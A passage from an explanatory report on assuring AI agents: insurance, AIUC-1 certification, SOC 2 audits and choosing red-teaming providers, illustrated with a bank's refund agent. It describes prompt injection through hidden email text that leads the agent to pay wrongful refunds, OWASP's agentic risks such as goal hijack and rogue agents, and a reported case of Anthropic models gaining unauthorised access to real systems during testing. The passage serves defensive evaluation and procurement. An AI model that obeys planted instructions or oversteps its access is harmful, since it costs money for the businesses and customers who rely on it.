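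It is also unclear who could make a claim. TBPN Digest says AIUC issued the policy to ElevenLabs, while Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes cover for the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. If the policy insures only ElevenLabs' own liability, the bank would probably have to show that ElevenLabs was legally responsible for a loss before it was paid. If the policy also insures customers, the bank might be able to claim directly.

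### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Part of the demand for such policies comes from doubt about whether ordinary policies cover AI. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy's general terms might include AI losses but never mention them. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* that AIUC had found more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure was silent. PYMNTS also noted that some industry figures considered AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

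AIUC has something to sell, but insurers' behaviour suggests that they are worried too. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Trout and colleagues say that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, says that AIG and Great American are also seeking to limit their liability.

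The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. That definition would include the refund agent because it writes emails, even though the larger danger is that it makes payments. But general liability policies mostly concern injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so a wrong refund would more likely lead to a dispute over cyber or professional liability cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and that agents have raised new questions. In the white text example, the attacker only sends an email and the agent makes the payments with its own valid permissions, so an insurer could argue that nobody gained unauthorised access.

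A think-tank has warned insurance brokers that policy wording that is silent on AI could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Some insurers have started to sell explicit cover. Armilla's policy covers agents' incorrect decisions and failures to escalate, with limits of $25 million per insured company and $5 million per model. In November, Cowbell launched a policy for smaller businesses, for scenarios that standard cyber and general liability policies don't cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). A vendor without an AIUC-1 certificate may therefore still have cover.

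### Why an insurer wants an audit

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are few claims involving agents, and the agents change quickly. Dattani proposes using test results as a substitute, which he describes as synthetic data about how a product will behave. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

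Accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one cause, such as a defect in a widely used model, hits many policyholders at once.

The first three terms give the expected loss. Suppose the refund agent handles a million emails a year and a typical wrong refund costs €40. The expected loss is about €20,000 a year at a failure rate of 0.05%, and €40 at a rate of one in a million. An agent with either failure rate could plausibly pass all 5,835 tests, so an insurer would have to rely heavily on judgment to choose a price between those two amounts.

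The type of test also doesn't match the risk. In Trout and colleagues' scheme, red teaming shows how bad a failure could get, while separate tests under normal conditions estimate how often failures occur. ElevenLabs says its certification involves adversarial simulations, but its main example of an insurable risk is an agent giving a customer incorrect information, which can easily happen without an attacker. Unless the 5,835 tests included many ordinary conversations, they are poor evidence of how often that happens.

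An audit also lets the insurer check applicants' questionnaire answers, which are often wrong, by mistake or on purpose. It can also help the insurer offer discounts for good safeguards. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports. A discount that large could give a vendor a reason to fix a weak control even if no customer had asked about it.

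Trout and colleagues note that an insurer could refuse a claim if the policyholder had fallen out of compliance with the standard. If the refund agent's vendor let its certificate lapse or misdescribed a control, the bank might learn after a loss that the agent's insurance was in dispute. The bank should ask whether cover depends on keeping the certificate, and who tells customers if the certificate lapses.

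Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, because one defect could affect many policyholders. A claims adjuster would then have to determine whether the model or the vendor's configuration caused a wrong refund, which they say is often impossible without proper logs. AIUC-1 makes recording the full chain of execution optional, so a certified vendor may lack the evidence it needs to win a claim. Such an exclusion would also be hard to reconcile with a policy sold as cover for hallucinations. The wording of ElevenLabs' policy isn't public, so it's unclear how its insurers dealt with this.

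Evidence that insurers' demands reduce harm is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that the top quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of premiums in claims than the market as a whole, and they attribute this partly to better risk selection and security requirements. But they define the top quarter as the insurers with the lowest payouts, so luck alone would produce some gap. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical of cyber insurers' ability to reduce harm.

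### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC tests strictly, it may lose a certification client and an insurance client at once. It also has a reason to write requirements that its own tests can measure, even if buyers need others more. ElevenLabs has a smaller conflict, because it advises AIUC on the voice-specific requirements that its own agents must meet.

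Zeltser compares AIUC's certification to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer that disliked its rating could go to another agency. Similarly, companies that build agents pay AIUC for certification, and Kvist agreed that the price was broadly in the five- to six-figure range. Only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates, so these companies can't yet go to another issuer, but they could choose a competing scheme if one became popular.

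Kvist replies that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game", which Moody's lacked. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC, that the company would become a managing general agent. Such a firm designs and sells policies for insurers, who pay the claims. AIUC's pay would depend on the profit from the policies, so it would earn little or nothing from them if losses were large. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

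The reply has some merit, but AIUC's losses are much smaller than the insurers'. Suppose AIUC charges a vendor $100,000 for certification and expects another $100,000 as its share of the profit on the vendor's policy. If the agent causes a $20 million loss, the insurers pay $20 million, while AIUC loses its profit share but keeps the certification fee. If it had refused the certificate, it would have earned neither. On that client alone, AIUC therefore earns more by being lenient, even after a $20 million loss. It could lose other income if the insurers calculate profit across all its policies or end the partnership, but claims may arrive years after the certification fees. Kvist also expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, so early losses may not prompt anyone to tighten the tests.

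AIUC could hardly promise to pay large claims itself. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million, less than the $50 million limit it advertises for its policies.

The incentive is also limited to losses that a policy covers. Going by its founders' description, AIUC certifies companies whether or not they buy its insurance, so a certified but uninsured agent could fail badly without reducing AIUC's share of underwriting profit. The same is true of risks that a client chose not to insure and losses that the policy excludes. AIUC could make its argument more persuasive by publishing what share of certified companies it insures and which risks their policies cover.

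Kvist's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Property insurers founded it in 1894 because they were paying for electrical fires. AIUC, by contrast, wrote its own standard and then found insurers to carry the risk, so the best check on its testing is probably the insurers' own review of the results. They have good reason to do one, with millions of dollars at stake on a single policy. A bank could ask ElevenLabs who the insurers are and whether they saw the failures as well as the total number of tests.

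## SOC 2 reports and the accountants' response to agents

Software vendors were giving customers SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports long before anyone certified or insured an AI agent, and the refund agent's vendor probably has one. To produce the report, a certified public accountant (CPA) examines the controls that protect a service company's systems and its customers' data, then signs an opinion on them. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the criteria. SOC reports date from 2011 and were once a niche product, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, but many companies now require one from any supplier that handles their data.

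### How the examination works

The vendor first chooses which of five "trust services categories" the examination will cover:

| Category | What the accountant would ask about the refund agent | A related question that may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Can only authorised people and software reach the payment system? | Will the agent misuse its own authorised access? |
| Availability | Does the service stay up as promised? | Does it make good decisions while it is up? |
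| Processing integrity | Are refunds complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised? | Would that hold for emails written to deceive it? |
| Confidentiality | Does the vendor protect the bank's confidential documents? | Can a customer talk the agent into quoting them? |
| Privacy | Does the vendor collect, keep and delete personal data as promised? | Will the agent mention one customer's order to another? |

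A SOC 2 examination can cover any combination of the five categories, according to Amy Pawlicki, the AICPA's vice president for assurance and advisory innovation, in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Nearly every vendor includes security. Many leave out processing integrity, the category most relevant to whether the agent pays the right refunds, so the bank should check for it before reading further.

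The vendor's management then writes a description of the system, including its software, staff, data and procedures, and lists the controls. The criteria are broad: one requires the vendor to restrict access to its systems, but the vendor decides how. AIUC-1 is more prescriptive because AIUC lists the controls it expects.

The accountant tests the vendor's controls by questioning staff, watching the controls in use, inspecting records or repeating a control independently. A Type 1 report contains the accountant's opinion on whether the vendor's description of its system is fair and its controls are suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

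Suppose the vendor's staff must approve every refund above €100. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant might check that the approval screen exists and has sensible settings. For a Type 2 report on the year to 30 June, the accountant would also take a sample of that year's refunds above €100 and check that each was approved. A Type 1 report is therefore weak evidence about any control that people must carry out repeatedly.

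When a test in a Type 2 examination reveals a failure, the accountant lists it as an exception, often with management's reply. Suppose the vendor changed the agent's instructions 180 times during the year, and two of the 25 changes the accountant sampled lacked the required approval. That suggests about 14 unapproved changes in total, though the true number could be more than 40. The accountant may still give a clean opinion if other controls, such as automatic tests before each release, were enough to meet the criterion. Otherwise the accountant would normally qualify the opinion and name the criterion the vendor failed to meet.

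A customer who reads only the opinion could miss those two changes. The bank should ask what they were, since one unapproved sentence in the instructions could affect every refund. It also shouldn't assume that a report without exceptions is better than one with a few, because undemanding tests may find no exceptions either.

### A clean report on the refund agent

Pawlicki describes SOC 2 as giving the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The level of assurance is how sure the accountant must be of the opinion, not how much the opinion covers. If the refund agent's vendor has a clean Type 2 report on security, the bank has good reason to believe that former employees lose their access, that engineers can't change the payment code on their own, and that someone investigates alerts. That assurance is valuable because a thief with an administrator's password could probably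 steal more than a customer with a cleverly worded email.

A SOC 2 report would provide little evidence about prompt injection. The current criteria don't mention it, so the vendor needn't list a control against it, and accountants don't normally test an agent by sending it hostile emails. Many vendors commission a penetration test, but the accountant usually only checks that it took place and that the vendor dealt with the findings. An attack hidden in an email as white text could succeed even though every listed control worked, and the next report could still be clean.

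Some auditing habits also suit ordinary software better than agents. Accountants often test an automated control only once because they expect software to do the same thing every time unless somebody changes it. A single test is fine for a refund cap enforced in code, but it is a poor way to check whether the model refuses refunds without proof of purchase, since the model's answers vary.

The vendor can also "carve out" its own suppliers, so that the accountant does not examine controls at companies such as the cloud host or the model's developer. The bank would need separate evidence about those controls. The vendor may also list controls that its customers have to operate, such as promptly removing departed bank employees from the approval queue. The accountant's opinion assumes that customers operate these controls.

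### The AICPA's changes of autumn 2026

Bramwell reported that the AICPA and AIUC call their joint offering of October 2026 the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

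The pairing makes sense because a Type 2 examination can show whether the vendor kept up its access reviews all year, which an AIUC-1 certification is usually too quick to show, while AIUC-1 adds attack tests and requirements written for agents. The pairing might also improve oversight of AIUC-1's auditors. US state laws reserve SOC 2 examinations for licensed CPAs, whose work is subject to professional standards and review by other accountants. If the AIUC-1 work comes under the same rules, AIUC will no longer be the only organisation checking its quality.

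But the two halves could still have different scopes. The accountant might examine the vendor's whole platform over a year, while AIUC tests one agent in one configuration. The bank should check that both cover the refund agent, and ask whether the accountant's opinion extends to AIUC's attack tests. The name "assurance certification" is also slightly awkward. Pawlicki stressed in April that SOC 2 is not a certification, but the AICPA was using that name six months later to promote a product that includes SOC 2.

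The AICPA also published a draft revision of the trust services criteria in October and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decision-making. Hidden instructions in an email are a form of prompt manipulation, so an accountant examining the refund agent would have a clear reason to ask about them.

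The vendor might not need a good answer, though. Points of focus help an accountant judge whether a vendor meets a criterion, but the vendor's controls don't have to address every one, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The vendor and accountant decide together whether the controls materially meet the criterion. The AICPA's previous revision updated the points of focus and left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). The new draft would also merge, drop and add criteria, but Umesh describes the AI material as points of focus. The draft would probably lead to more questions about prompt injection, but it wouldn't guarantee that anybody tests for it.

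The new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. If that date refers to the start of the period examined, a report on calendar year 2028 would reach the bank in early 2029. At one release per quarter, AIUC would have revised AIUC-1 eight or nine more times by then. Vendors could adopt the new criteria early, and a bank with some bargaining power could ask them to.

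In November the AICPA proposed an update to the description criteria, which govern how management describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria could matter a great deal for agents, because a customer needs a clear description to judge the scope of an examination. A vendor might currently describe the refund agent only as an automated customer-service module. The most useful change would be to require the model's name and version, the tools it can call, and the decisions it makes without human approval.

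A good description would also cover AI that operates the controls. KPMG advises accountants and their clients to consider this role as well as AI's role in delivering services. For example, the refund agent's vendor might use a second model to review access logs. The accountant would then need evidence that this model detects suspicious logins, not just a record that it ran every night.

### Fast and cheap reports

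All these changes depend on the accountant doing the work. The vendor pays for the report and usually wants it clean, quick and cheap. The bank relies on the report but sees little of how the accountant prepared it.

Dozens of software companies now sell tools for collecting SOC 2 evidence. The Journal of Accountancy reports that some promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most of these companies are not CPA firms and can't sign a report, so some refer their clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. The marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

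Suppose a firm with ten examiners signs 1,000 reports a year. At 1,800 working hours per examiner, it has 18 hours for each report. If a typical client has 80 controls, that leaves less than 14 minutes per control, even if nobody spends any time on planning or writing. The examiners could do little more than accept the software's output and the client's statements.

An accountant might reasonably finish a Type 1 report quickly, because it concerns a single date. A Type 2 report examines how controls worked over a period of time, so a vendor that installs its controls on Monday can't have an honest one by Friday.

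Some of the people raising these concerns stand to gain from them. Journal of Accountancy belongs to the AICPA, and one of the critics it quotes on template reports works for Schellman, which competes for the same clients. *SOC 2 reports reimagined*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, argues instead that SOC 2 audits will keep getting easier, faster and cheaper, and that auditors who avoid the new tools will miss chances to offer something more valuable. This is partly right, because a tool connected to the vendor's systems could check the refund cap every day of the year, while an accountant working by hand might check it on one or two dates.

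The bigger danger is that the tool's seller gains influence over the accountant. The AICPA's ethics guidance, summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, identifies risky arrangements, including exclusive referrals, deadlines set by the seller, and packages in which the seller sets the examination fee. Some contracts require the accountant to pay the seller for access to evidence. An accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one software company has a reason to avoid upsetting that company's customers by reporting many exceptions.

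### The allegations against Delve

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (March 2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a compliance software startup, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and other compliance reports and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The American Bazaar reported that the accusers also alleged that board meetings and tests were invented and that Delve generated conclusions on the auditors' behalf.

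Delve disputes the allegations. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc. also reported that several clients had announced moves to rival platforms. Delve later left Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed it, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor.

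Templates could explain some of the resemblance, since every SOC 2 report draws on the AICPA's criteria and many startups run similar controls on the same cloud services. They wouldn't explain the invented meetings or the conclusions written before any testing that the accusers allege.

IANS points out that companies that relied on such reports may face liability and regulatory scrutiny if the reports are flawed. These could include customers that never dealt with Delve. A bank that approved the refund agent based on a fabricated report, for example, might have to explain why it didn't look more closely.

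### What peer review can catch

The AICPA's main check on its members' work is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a selection of its engagements, normally every three years. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to compare several engagements, often about five, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients can lead a reviewer to conclude that the work doesn't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay for an outside review of finished engagements.

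Comparing five reports should expose a firm that copies all of its reports, but is less likely to catch one that does most of its work properly. If one in ten of a firm's reports is signed without proper work, a reviewer who picks five at random has a 59% chance of picking none of them. Peer review also doesn't cover people who sign reports without a licence. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, but the law can't be enforced against them until somebody notices what they are doing.

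Buyers can do some of this checking themselves. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) explains that the AICPA has a database of firms' peer review status and the date of their latest review. Plante Moran, itself an audit firm, also suggests asking for the peer review report and asking whether the auditor has a relationship with a tool provider. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, recommends checking whether the report fits the system. A buyer of the refund agent would have good reason to call the auditor if the system description never mentioned a language model or refunds.

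## OWASP's guide to choosing a red-teaming provider

The accountant who signs a SOC 2 report usually checks only that somebody attacked the system and that the vendor dealt with the findings. How much the bank can learn from this depends on who the attackers were and how they worked. In February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide for buyers of such tests that covers both firms that supply people and firms that sell software. Its criteria are easier to understand for a buyer who knows how an engagement runs, from permission to retest.

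### An engagement on the refund agent

Testers need authorisation first, because attacking someone else's computers without permission is a crime in most countries. The refund agent's vendor can authorise attacks on its own software, but not on the cloud host, the company that runs the payment server or the bank's approval queue. The written scope should list every system the testers may touch and who gave permission for each. It should also set the test dates and name someone who can stop the test at any hour.

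The testers and the vendor then agree on a threat model, which describes the attackers to imitate, what they want and what they can already do. For the refund agent, these might include a customer who wants an undeserved refund and a dishonest employee at the company that runs the payment server. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the example of a bank to show why this choice matters. Lockpicks help a red team test the building's locks, but they may look suspicious to employees and spoil a test of whether a stranger can talk his way in. If the bank is mainly worried about its staff, testing with the wrong tools can give it a false sense of security. Similarly, testers who only send emails to the refund agent will learn little about what the dishonest employee could do.

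The next decision is how much access to give the testers. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes how DeepKeep, an Israeli security company, attacked a fictional travel assistant that Milliman had built. DeepKeep worked only through the assistant's public endpoint and never saw the code. At one point the assistant confirmed a free hotel night that nobody had authorised. DeepKeep could see the confirmation, but presumably not the booking record. For the refund agent, the testers should at least be able to read the payment log, which would show whether the vendor had lost money or only sent an embarrassing email.

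Access to the code partly makes up for the testers' lack of time, since they may have three weeks while a real attacker can keep trying for a year. That is a reason to grant it even though some vendors may prefer black-box access, which is all a real attacker would have. Seeing the code would help the testers find the weak validation code that lets a customer claim a refund on a stranger's order.

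The testers need a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and limits as the real one, but with invented customers and fake money. The copy also has to be isolated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left an evaluation environment connected to the internet, and that Anthropic's models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Before the first attack on the refund agent, somebody should test that a connection from the test environment to an outside address fails.

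A scenario sets out the attacker's goal, the starting conditions and what counts as success, such as a refund going to a customer who has returned nothing. The testers write down the success condition before the first run so nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. They then vary the wording of the attacks, spread some over several emails, and include ordinary emails for comparison.

Suppose the team has 6,000 runs, enough to try 10 scenarios 600 times each or 200 scenarios 30 times each. Thirty runs of a scenario have a 96% chance of exposing a weakness that appears one time in ten, but only a 14% chance if it appears one time in 200. Six hundred runs would raise that 14% to 95%, but only if the weakness lay in one of the ten scenarios the team had chosen. A reasonable compromise is to start with many scenarios and use the remaining runs on those where the agent came close to failing,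 such as when it requested a wrong payment and the cap blocked it.

Grading an attack is easy when success means the agent made a payment, because graders can check the payment log. It is harder when success means the agent revealed something about another customer, because a person or a second model has to read the replies. If a second model wrongly flagged 1% of 6,000 harmless replies, somebody would have 60 false alarms to check. Any leaks it missed would be a bigger problem, because probably nobody would recheck those replies.

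The testers rate severity by combining the harm an attack could do with how easily someone could carry it out. The rating should take account of how often an attacker can try, because repeated attempts can make a seemingly minor attack serious. For example, if an email trick pays €100 and works one time in 50, a person who sent 1,000 emails a day would collect about €2,000 a day, at almost no cost, until a daily cap or a member of staff stopped them.

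The report should give the number of attempts for each scenario, including failed ones, because ten successful attacks out of 20 mean something different from ten out of 6,000. It should also identify the configuration tested and include the trace of each successful attack, so that the vendor's engineers can reproduce it. If the vendor gives the bank only a summary, the bank can ask for the counts and the configuration without asking for the attacks themselves, which the vendor has good reason to keep private.

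After the vendor makes its fixes, the testers try again. A hurried vendor might just tell the agent to reject the exact wording of the successful attacks. The agent could then pass a retest with the same emails but fail with slightly different ones, so the testers should withhold some variations from the vendor. They should also resend the ordinary emails, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass every test for wrongful payments.

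Milliman's results show why the ordinary emails matter. After the attacks, Milliman tried DeepKeep's firewall on the messages that users sent to the assistant. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, which met the agreed targets. If the refund agent received a million genuine emails and 1,000 attacks a year, a firewall with the same error rates would let 60 attacks through and block 40,000 genuine emails. Milliman does not say how many attacks the 94% is based on, and DeepKeep both found the weaknesses and sells the firewall, so a retest by another firm would be more convincing.

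### The ten agentic risks as a checklist

OWASP also publishes a list of ten risk categories for agentic applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. A buyer can use it to check whether a proposed engagement leaves anything out. For the refund agent, the list might lead to these tests:

| Category | What the testers would try to find out | Evidence they would need |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Can text in an email make the agent serve the sender's aims instead of the refund policy? | Replies and tool calls |
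| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Can someone get the agent to use its approved payment tool for a wrong refund? | Payment log |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Can the agent reach orders or sums that its task doesn't require? | Permission settings, access log |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | What happens if an outside tool changes after approval? | List of components and versions |
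| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Can anything in an email or attachment end up running as code? | Hosting logs |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Can one customer's false claim affect another customer's refund? | Stored notes and retrieved documents |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | If two agents share the work, does the one that pays accept forged messages? | Messages between the agents |
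| ASI08 Cascading failures | Can one bad record or timeout cause many wrong refunds? | Traces of complete runs |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Can the agent's summary persuade staff to approve a refund they should refuse? | Approval screens and staff decisions |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Does the agent stay within its operating envelope over weeks of work? | Several weeks of logs |

Few of these tests are possible from an email account alone. In Milliman's exercise, for example, DeepKeep's nine findings fall into six of the ten categories, with none in identity abuse, supply chain, communication between agents or cascading failures. Those four mostly concern infrastructure that an outsider can't see, so the testers had little chance of finding out whether the travel assistant was weak there too. Milliman's summary nevertheless describes the guardrail as open to bypass across "virtually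 the entire OWASP taxonomy".

Some of the labels are also loose. Milliman labels an invented story about conflict between locals and tourists as "rogue agents". It labels the assistant's habit of writing code on request as "unexpected code execution", although the finding doesn't mention any code being run. A provider that labels findings this loosely can cover most of the list with easy tests. The categories overlap too. The email with hidden text could count as goal hijack, as tool misuse, or, if a staff member approved the refund, as trust exploitation. The bank should therefore ask which tests the provider ran for each category and not put much weight on how many categories a report covers.

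The supply chain category may need a separate provider. Specialised scanners can examine the MCP servers an agent connects to, but a firm that is good at crafting deceptive emails may not offer server scanning.

### OWASP's questions for providers

The guide divides AI systems into simple and advanced. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* explains that simple systems include customer-facing chatbots, internal assistants for HR or IT, and systems that answer questions from company documents. A provider testing these should be able to hold long adversarial conversations, pose as different kinds of user, attack document retrieval and repeat its attempts. Advanced systems include agents that call tools, systems built on MCP and groups of agents that work together. For these, OWASP also expects the provider to track what the system stores between sessions and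 test whether an ordinary user's agent can reach an administrator's tools.

The refund agent is an advanced system because it calls a payment tool. The division is mainly useful for stopping a vendor from buying a chatbot test for an agent that spends money. usd AG's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), a critique by a German firm that sells such tests, calls the division too broad because a supposedly simple chatbot may process sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger actions. The objection seems right about data, since a chatbot that only looks up orders could still reveal thousands of home addresses. But a chatbot that triggers actions is arguably an advanced system, so that part of the objection is mostly about labels. A buyer would do better to start from the worst thing the system could do.

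OWASP gives buyers checklists and questionnaires for comparing providers. Many of the criteria come down to the following:

| Subject | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Scenarios written for this system, with new findings | A stock collection of jailbreaks presented as original work |
| Depth | Attacks over several turns and sessions | One-off prompts |
| Target | Tool calls and the actions that follow | The model's text only |
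| Results | Findings that others can reproduce, with a person checking the severe ones | A score with no explanation of how the provider calculates severity |
| Coverage | A clear account of what the test includes | "One-click" testing or complete coverage |
| Client data | Specific rules on storage, access and sharing with outside model providers | Vague assurances |

The last row is easy to overlook. A red team that succeeds against the refund agent will have working attacks on a payment system and perhaps some real customers' emails. If it uses a commercial model to write or grade attacks, the company behind that model may receive them too. OWASP treats self-hosted testing as an important option for sensitive environments, and a bank's refund system probably qualifies.

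OWASP calls offerings that run only a packaged set of prompts "jailbreak-only". These prompts give the vendor a quick way to check whether well-known jailbreaks still work on the refund agent, and running the same set against each release makes it easier to spot a decline. But stock prompts aren't tailored to how this agent matches order numbers to customers, so somebody has to write a specific test to find out whether it pays a refund on a stranger's order.

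Provider claims about custom work are hard to check from a sales presentation. A vendor with enough engineering time could build a copy of the refund agent with five deliberate faults, including the weak validation code, and give each bidder a day with it. With so few faults and so little time, the results would be noisy, but they would still reveal more than a list of past clients. OWASP's preference for new findings also gives providers a reason to present trivial oddities as discoveries, and testing them on deliberate faults would reduce that problem.

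For advanced systems, OWASP wants providers to measure rates such as how often an agent makes an unsafe tool call and how often one agent contaminates another. A rate is useful only if the buyer knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose testers hold 50 conversations of 20 messages each with the refund agent, and 20 messages lead to unsafe tool calls. The provider could report a rate of 2% per message. But if each unsafe call came in a different conversation, attackers succeeded in 40% of conversations, which is closer to what the bank wants to know. A buyer who compares a provider's figures with published success rates from large attack trials first needs to check what each rate is a percentage of.

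OWASP also asks whether a provider's tools can run automatically with each software release, contain destructive tool calls in a sandbox and replay a multi-step attack exactly. Without exact replay, the vendor's engineers could spend days trying to reproduce a failure that appears one time in 200.

The most important objection from usd AG is that the guide treats AI red teaming too much in isolation, even though AI systems are part of websites, apps and internal services. A breach at the consulting firm McKinsey supports the objection. According to Milliman, an autonomous agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026 through a conventional database flaw and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. Testers who only tried to manipulate the model would probably have missed that flaw.

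Another OWASP document, the AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, separates conventional penetration testing, validation of the model's performance and tests of whether the model withstands attacks. The refund agent's vendor needs all three, and a buyer who relies on the February guide alone might pay for only the last. Giving one team both the conventional and the AI work may make sense, since an attacker could use a flaw in the website to plant text that the agent later reads.

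### People and automated tools

Software is the only realistic way to measure rare failures and retest every release, because manual testing is too slow. If a skilled tester needs ten minutes to write an attack, send it and study the result, 6,000 attempts would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Software could make as many attempts in a night or two.

People are better than automated tools at deciding what to test. A tester who reads the refund policy may notice that it treats gifts differently from ordinary purchases and build a scenario around that. In Milliman's exercise, DeepKeep used an automated agent to run attacks at scale, while researchers handled the trickier conversations by hand.

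usd AG complains that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence, and argues that they can't yet provide the creative analysis of an experienced tester. A firm that sells its experts' time would be expected to take that view, and the argument is getting weaker as AI agents improve. The agent that attacked McKinsey needed less than two hours. It exploited a well-known type of flaw, however, so its success is better evidence of speed than of creativity.

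PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is free, open-source software from Microsoft that automatically sends attacks to a model, adapts them to the replies and scores the results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) examines the tool in detail and compares it with an earlier guide to red teaming agents that the alliance wrote with the OWASP AI Exchange. That guide covers 12 categories of threat, including manipulation of an agent's goals, exploitation of its memory and collusion between agents.

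The alliance rates PyRIT at over 95% for automating core red teaming, such as sending prompts, scoring replies and keeping logs. It gives PyRIT 90% for its potential to be built into a software release process and 80% for testing how a model responds to agent-related attacks, but only 40% for checking what an agent actually does and 30% for built-in reporting. These percentages look more like expert judgments than measurements, so small differences between them probably don't mean much.

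According to the alliance's capability table, PyRIT supports three of seven types of test specific to agents: role escalation, memory poisoning and goal manipulation. It partly supports tests of tool misuse and of behaviour over long periods. It doesn't support tracking an agent's internal state or testing several agents together.

Even in the supported tests, PyRIT has no access to the permission system around an agent, so a role escalation test only shows how the model responds to a conversation about roles. With the refund agent, PyRIT could raise a false alarm by recording a reply that promises €5,000 when the payment system had refused the request. It could also miss a theft by recording a polite refusal from an agent that had already called the payment tool.

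A team could fix this by connecting PyRIT to the payment log or a simulated payment system. The alliance says this takes extra engineering, because PyRIT has built-in connections to only a few kinds of target. Users also have to write their own attack sets, since PyRIT has no official curated library. The alliance does list pre-built libraries as a strength in one passage of its evaluation, but later lists their absence as a limitation.

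PyRIT also needs an expert to choose the objectives, pick the models that write and grade the attacks, and investigate suspicious results. Many models refuse to write attacks, and the quality of attacks and grades varies by model. The alliance calls PyRIT a "force-multiplier" for human testers, which seems fair. A provider that uses it may be doing excellent work or just running a free tool with default settings, so the vendor should ask who designed the scenarios and how the team confirmed what the agent did.

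The evaluation covers a single tool, and its setup used OpenAI's GPT-4, an old model by June 2026. The model's age matters little for whether PyRIT can see tool calls, but it makes the results weak evidence of how well PyRIT's attacks would work on current models. In January 2026, Databricks packaged PyRIT with other security tools in a toolkit called BlackIce, which makes installation easier, but a team would still have to connect the tools to the system under test.

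### The dispute over Cathedral

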